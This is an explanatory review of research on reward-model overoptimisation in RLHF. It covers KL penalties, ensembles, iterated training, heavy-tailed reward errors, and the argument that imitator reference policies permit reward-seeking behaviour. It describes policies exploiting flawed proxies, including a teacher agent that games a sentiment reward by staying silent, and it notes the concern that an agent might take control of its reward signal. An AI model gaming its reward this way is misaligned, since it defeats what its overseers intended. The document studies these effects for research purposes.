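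Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, call the early evidence of this kind anecdotal. Evaluating a few policies can show that quality can fall, but finding where it peaks and what shifts the peak requires measurements at many points along many training runs, which takes more human labour than most projects can supply.

### A reward model in place of the raters

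In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided the cost of human judgements by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, in place of people. This model's score was the gold reward. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, already trained on human-written demonstrations. It produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as better. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest were used for testing.

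Both the proxy that drove the optimisation and the gold model could now score every answer. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. The second, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy has a simple formula. Let u be the chosen answer's rank among all possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹ at u, where a single random answer has density 1. The average of log u under the first density is −1/n,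 so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence grows very slowly with effort. Choosing from 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 costs 10.

### Two fitted curves

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance between policies, so the researchers worked with its square root, d = √KL. The gold reward R in their experiments followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d),

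reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the losses build up.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d. The gain over the starting policy falls to zero at d = a/b for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b) for reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for some illustrative values, all with a = 1.

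| Method | b | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

The values in the table are invented, so they can't be used to judge which method is better, but they illustrate how sensitive the peak is to b. Cutting b by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 nats to 106, while the same proportional cut moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 11.1. A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for another that is only somewhat better.

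A run does not have to stop exactly at the peak, however, to keep most of the gain. Stopping a reinforcement-learning run at half the KL of the peak loses about 5 per cent of the maximum gain, and continuing to double the KL loses about 8 per cent. For best-of-n, the losses are 9 and 17 per cent. These percentages follow from the shape of the curves and are the same for any positive a and b.

The number of answers required also limits over-optimisation in best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. A reinforcement-learning run has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

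The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the PPO formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the curve still matched the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They tested the PPO formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and checking the fit against the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing such runs. It also cannot be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that flaw, but the modified formula extrapolated much worse.

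### Noise flattens the curve, extrapolation bends it down

Part of the gap between proxy and gold needs no clever exploitation. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Answers that score c above average on the proxy are then better on the gold reward by an average of

c × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy reward is matched by an increase in the gold reward. This fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but cannot make it fall.

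The fall in true quality needs another explanation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may favour length far beyond the point where it helps. The paper interprets the coefficient a as the loss due to noise and b as mostly reflecting failures outside the training data. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the two causes separately.

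### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In the best-of-n runs, a and b both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In the PPO runs, one value of a fitted every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a smaller b makes true quality peak later and at a higher value.

More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were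 trained on.

Policy size seemed to have little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better level than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

### The same KL means different things

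PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. A KL of 10 nats is small for PPO but is about the most that best-of-n can reach in practice. Part of a policy's KL can come from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. In plots of gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold reward peaked higher.

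Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since measured how much of this is waste. They start from the best KL-regularised policy π, for which log(π/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging this over answers from π gives D(π ‖ π_ref), and averaging it over answers from the reference policy gives −D(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting one from the other cancels log Z and leaves

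E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = β [ D(π ‖ π_ref) + D(π_ref ‖ π) ].

This is the exact reward gain of the optimal policy, and one can estimate it by reweighting samples from the untrained model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL. PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, stayed well below it. The result agrees with the older finding about KL efficiency. However, it concerns how efficiently a method raises a given reward, and a method that raises a flawed proxy more efficiently can also over-optimise it at a lower KL.

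### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

In one set of runs, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* added a KL penalty to PPO, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Without the penalty, the KL from the initial policy kept growing throughout training. With it, the KL levelled off, and did so sooner when the penalty was stronger. But a penalised run that settled at a given KL had about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run passing through that KL. Someone who could see the gold reward would therefore have done as well by stopping the unpenalised run early.

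At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, penalised runs scored higher on the proxy reward than unpenalised runs, but showed no measurable gain in gold reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers left it out of all their other runs.

They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL from the starting point. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

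Coste and colleagues tested the penalty in a similar set-up with open models. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which lowered final performance considerably. This fits the early-stopping account, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline in true quality can also stop the policy before quality peaks, while a weaker one lets it go past the peak. Penalties can still be useful, because a run that stops early is better than one that goes too far, but both studies are evidence against the idea that a penalty makes the proxy safer to optimise at the same distance.

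In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that a policy taken partway through training may not be the best one available at its KL, an objection that applies to any comparison of this type. They therefore trained policies to near convergence at several penalty strengths instead of following single runs. The objection is weaker against the 2022 result than it first seems, because the penalised policies there were better optimised at the same KL but scored no higher on the gold reward.

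### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and related methods fit the policy directly to human comparisons. They treat β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward and adjust the policy so that preferred answers have a higher implicit reward than rejected ones. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect them to avoid over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Under the loosest constraints,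 the models were often at their best after training on a quarter of the data.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and the best-of-n formula, d(a − b·d), is a quadratic in d. The data support the use of √KL and a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better. The formulas differ most far outside the range of the fit, so it would be unwise to rely on either there.

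Model size had a clearer effect here than in the PPO experiments. The 1B model reached high KL and its quality began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. This need not contradict the earlier finding about policy size, because in direct methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

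Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons of the first two. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could give each of them half the probability, or give nearly all of it to the third answer, which no one has rated. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

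Ordinary training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was almost unrelated to the win rate. Correcting for answer length, a well-known source of bias in this kind of training, changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes may not score highly on the others. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four of the models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The mean favours the first answer, 1.8 to 1.5, but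 the minimum favours the second, 1.5 to 1, as does the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, 1.5 to 0.52.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. In some runs, a quarter of the comparisons were deliberately mislabelled, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. For 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. This was a twentieth of the penalty a single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

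Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, differing only in the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out summaries, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But once optimisation began, they disagreed, and two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model.

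Some errors were common to every member, so no ensemble could remove them. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. These errors persist because, if each model's error is split into a shared part and an independent part, averaging k models divides the variance of the independent part by k but leaves the shared part unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for KL-regularised training. With unbiased errors, a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the gold reward, but shared errors remain.

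Too much pessimism about the proxy can also reduce true quality. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a peak gold reward of 0.79 for training against the worst plausible reward around a single proxy, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO and 1.43 for their own less pessimistic method.

### Retraining the reward model along the way

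Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. The 2022 formula makes a prediction about this. Suppose k rounds each move the policy a distance d/k, the distances add up, and a and b stay the same. The total gold reward is then

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance would give. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. The researchers offered this as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

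In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Most variants used eight random seeds. After one round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once KL passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains levelled off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

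The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. By the fourth round, its reward model had four times as much data as in the first, so part of the improvement may come from quantity alone. The extra data can't explain all of it, because using only the newest comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also helped considerably.

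These experiments do not cleanly test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The variant closest to that assumption did worst. Its policy never recovered from over-optimisation in the early rounds, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. But Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to over-optimise, whereas the formula describes many short steps. Their results are therefore better evidence about the danger of building on a damaged policy than about the value of frequent updates.

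Researchers can also update the reward model continuously without new labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, had the reward model sort the policy's answers into better and worse than expected, then trained it on that sorting. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose modestly, from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. However, a reward model that is confidently wrong about some type of answer will carry that mistake into its own training data.

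### Newer models and more data

The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this with much stronger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached.

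That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M fit almost equally well, at 99.0 per cent, and marginally better when the labels were noisy. The tests favoured √(log M) over log M only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

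A simple model explains both the slow growth and the √KL in the older curves. Let the gold rewards of possible answers be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a standard inequality says that a policy with KL divergence K from a starting policy that knows nothing of the rewards can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Increasing M from a thousand to a million raises this second limit by about 38 per cent. Once K exceeds roughly log M, allowing more KL divergence brings no further gain.

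The model explains why true quality rises and plateaus, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limits, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the average gold reward given the data. On average, this proxy is right about the answers a policy selects, so optimising it further does not lower true quality, but this is not guaranteed for trained reward models.

The experiments also covered only a small range of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Their second method reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers as a KL-regularised optimum would, and reweighting that many samples can never produce more than 9 nats of KL. PPO runs reach much higher KL, where Wolf and colleagues saw the gold reward collapse.

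### What a synthetic gold reward can show

Experiments with a gold model are good evidence on how a learned reward differs from the judge it learned from, and on whether size, data or an ensemble narrows the difference, because researchers know the target exactly and can measure it at every step. The rise and then fall in true quality has now appeared with several model families and training methods, and it matches the early human data on summaries. But the position of the peak depends on the proxy, the gold model and the algorithm, so an engineer can't take a safe KL value from any of these papers.

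A gold model's scores also cannot be used to detect its own mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a muddled answer about potholes letting water in and damaging vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's, so the change from 1,000 to 30,000 answers counts as an improvement in the experiment.

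Gold and proxy models may also share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate answers that the others score highly, and in the 2022 study both gold and proxy were GPT-3 models. If those two shared errors, the measured fall in quality understates the real one. Using a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies reduces this risk, as does using an outside judge such as GPT-4, but each of these judges is still a proxy for human judgement. Human raters can also err by choosing answers that only appear to be what they want.

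The models in the 2022 study were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately. The researchers expected that the fitted curves might not hold for models that could, which is another reason to extrapolate cautiously.

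## When a KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation

Keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy small does not always limit the harm from a flawed proxy, even though true quality in the reward-model experiments fell only after the policy had moved some distance from the reference. Two papers show how this can happen. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) attribute the problem to rare but enormous errors in the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, attribute it to a reference policy that only imitates the people whom designers trust. Capping the reward removes the danger from enormous errors but does not fix the problem with the reference policy.

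### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. Let F(x) be the probability, under the reference policy, that the error exceeds x. The error is *heavy-tailed* if

exp(sx) F(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0,

which means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A power law such as 1/x² is heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is extreme, not that both are fairly large.

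### A large proxy gain for a hundredth of a nat

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the proxy reward is heavy-tailed too. One can then build a policy with a high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. Choose a threshold t, raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The favoured answers score at least t each, so they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. The KL divergence from the reference policy is

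(c/t) log( (c/t) / F(t) ) + (1 − c/t) log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − F(t)) ),

where F now refers to the proxy reward. The second term is slightly negative and vanishes as t grows, so the cost is roughly the probability of the favoured answers times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose.

Take F(t) = t⁻², c = 10 and t = 10,000. The reference policy scores above 10,000 once in 100 million answers, and the new policy does so once in 1,000, which is 100,000 times as often. The logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so the first term is 0.0115 nats and the total is 0.0105. In return, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10. (The actual gain is about 20, because answers above the threshold average twice the threshold under this distribution.)

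With an exponential tail, F(t) = exp(−t), the same move costs almost a thousand times as much.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with tail t⁻² (nats) | KL with tail exp(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

Under the power law, the logarithm grows like log t, so the cost, which is c/t times the logarithm, goes to zero. Under the exponential, the logarithm grows like t, so the cost approaches c. For other heavy tails, F(t) eventually exceeds exp(−st) for any s > 0, so the cost is eventually below (c/t) × st = cs. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the cost again goes to zero.

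For an exponential distribution with mean 1, there are ways to raise the average that need less KL divergence than this construction, but raising it by 10 always takes at least 7.6 nats. Thinner tails give tighter limits. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the √KL limit given earlier for normally distributed rewards holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the standard deviation is 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can then raise the average reward by at most 0.14.

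Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models. Adding a given token to a text always gives the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over answers there is a token-by-token policy that reproduces it with the same total KL.

They also prove that a small KL divergence can raise a light-tailed true reward only slightly. Some policies therefore have an enormous proxy reward and a true reward no better than the reference policy's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because training achieves nothing useful in such a case but need not do any harm. In the example, about 999 answers in 1,000 come from the reference policy's usual range, so any harm depends on what the remaining answer is like, which the theorem does not specify.

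### Why independence matters

The same paper proves that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the best KL-regularised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The one-step formula shows why. An answer with true reward v and error x gets its reference probability multiplied by

exp((v + x)/β) = exp(v/β) exp(x/β).

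If the true reward v and the proxy's error x are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the optimised policy, and v has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy. Some of the optimised policy's KL divergence comes from favouring outputs with high error, but this doesn't lower the true reward at a given β. The argument requires exp(x/β) to have a finite average under the reference policy, which fails when x is heavy-tailed.

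Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They illustrate the danger with a proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, because only they have errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the top-scoring answers tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because answers with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a given proxy score, but in either case the true reward stops improving.

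Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. They select answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m and let m grow. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches m times

( Var(true) + Cov ) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) + 2 Cov ),

where Cov is the covariance of the true reward and the error. When the true reward varies more than the error, this is always positive, and selection keeps helping. But suppose that the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point, without a heavy tail anywhere.

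Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the fall in gold reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. This is the most plausible explanation, but heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's models, which outsiders could not test, would also explain the fall.

Tail weight still matters when the error is independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with power-law errors that depend on the true reward. In it, the true reward falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa's forum post about the result, one reader argued that without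 independence almost nothing is predictable, and the outcome could be catastrophic, harmless or even better than expected. This is a fair point about the true reward, but the low-KL construction does not require independence.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

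Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward but add 13.4 nats of KL divergence, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it does not rule out a sequence that would gain more reward for the same divergence.

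A bounded reward rules out this failure. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, as a verifier's usually does in RLVR, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most 0.07. Clipping a reward makes it bounded but can introduce another error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits.

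Kwa and colleagues do not think that ordinary penalised training is likely to end in catastrophic Goodhart, even with heavy-tailed errors. They expect the proxy reward and the KL divergence to grow together, which would allow the true reward to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The argument for this concern is informal. A policy at its KL limit can adopt a more extreme exploit only if it uses exploits less often or gives up improvements in its ordinary answers. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, giving up those improvements loses less proxy reward than using exploits less often.

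### A test with artificially heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier artificially. They raised the absolute value of each score from a small reward model to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the transformed scores with GRPO. A stronger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold reward.

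With a KL penalty at β = 1 and stretched scores, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With penalties that penalised large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, the gold reward rose and then levelled off.

The researchers then let heavy tails arise naturally, training a model to find token patterns that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores too highly. The KL-penalised policy's target score kept rising, while its score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

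These results show that a KL penalty works poorly with extreme scores, but they do not reproduce the failure in the theorem, where the proxy reward is enormous while the KL divergence is close to zero. In these results, the damage came as the divergence grew. The power transformation also changes the scale of the reward, turning a score of 2 into 256 at a power of 8. This may weaken a penalty with a fixed β, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group should offset part of the effect.

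### Why an imitator cannot rule out strange behaviour

Cohen and colleagues assume a reward between 0 and 1, so their argument does not depend on heavy tails. Designers would like to keep the new policy close to the behaviour of people they trust, but the reference policy is usually an imitator, a model trained to predict what such people would do. Training makes the divergence from the people to the imitator small, and the penalty makes the divergence from the new policy to the imitator small, but together these do not guarantee that the new policy is close to the people.

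For example, suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator can be as low as −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator appears very accurate. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but the divergence from that policy to the people is infinite.

More training data shrinks such probabilities in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, the data do not show what people would do, so a careful imitator must assign some probability to many behaviours. It assigns an especially large share to simple behaviour, because it gives more weight to simple explanations.

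Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward after it.
2. For each program that might describe the demonstrator, write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then switches to the reward-seeking policy. The variant is longer by some number of bits, L, which covers a description of the event, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant.
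3. Before the event, each variant makes the same predictions as its original. The data cannot separate them, so each variant keeps at least 2⁻ᴸ of its original's weight.
4. Added together, the variants hold at least 2⁻ᴸ of the imitator's total weight. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴸ times its probability under the reward-seeking policy.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is then at most L log 2, and so is the KL divergence.

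If L were 30 bits, the KL divergence from the imitator would be at most 21 nats. This bound covers everything the agent does from the event until the end of the period under study, however long that is. Until the event, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence.

The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, so the agent may have to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit that is too loose for safety therefore stays too loose for a very long time.

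The theorem shows that high-reward behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty, but it does not show that this behaviour is harmful. For that, the paper relies on a separate assumption, supported by earlier theoretical work, that an agent close to the maximum of an imperfect reward is likely to do something its designers would reject, such as taking control of the reward signal.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

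Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward after each reply. Mixtral was also the reference policy. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

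With an ordinary per-token KL penalty, either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers instead built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed total KL budget per episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a series of blank turns earns a steady reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more turns into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not become completely silent, but it did become much quieter.

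When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts of the teachers' behaviour, it preferred the unmodified model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent.

A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always behave in a way that the reference policy would in only about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its KL divergence from Mixtral indicated.

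The experiment covers six finished runs (the researchers discarded a seventh as poorly optimised), one opening conversation and a deliberately crude reward. It confirms that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with a modest KL divergence. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the theoretical claim that behaviour is simple *because* it earns the maximum reward, since the agent's silence is simple for other reasons.

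### Total KL and KL per token

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several blank replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL divergence.

The average KL per token is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose starting an unwanted pattern adds 10 nats of KL, and the agent then follows the reference policy's own predictions. The average is 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000, so the longer text looks safer even though the agent spends far longer in the unwanted pattern. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 100 nats over the longer text, enough to start ten such patterns.

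Cohen and colleagues checked this by doubling the episode to 512 tokens while keeping the total KL budget the same. This halved the average KL budget per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. The researchers advise engineers to think in terms of total KL.

### A more pessimistic reference policy

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the reference policy. They take a set of the most credible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and assign each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use a weighted average instead.

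Suppose three equally credible explanations give three actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0). Averaging them gives the third action a probability of about 3 per cent, which an agent could exploit. Taking the lowest probability for each action gives (0.6, 0.2, 0), which rules the third action out. These probabilities add up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

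A large enough set contains the true description of the demonstrator with high probability. When it does, the pessimistic probability of every action is at or below the true probability. Lower reference probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, so any policy that stays within a KL limit against the pessimistic reference also stays within it against the demonstrator.

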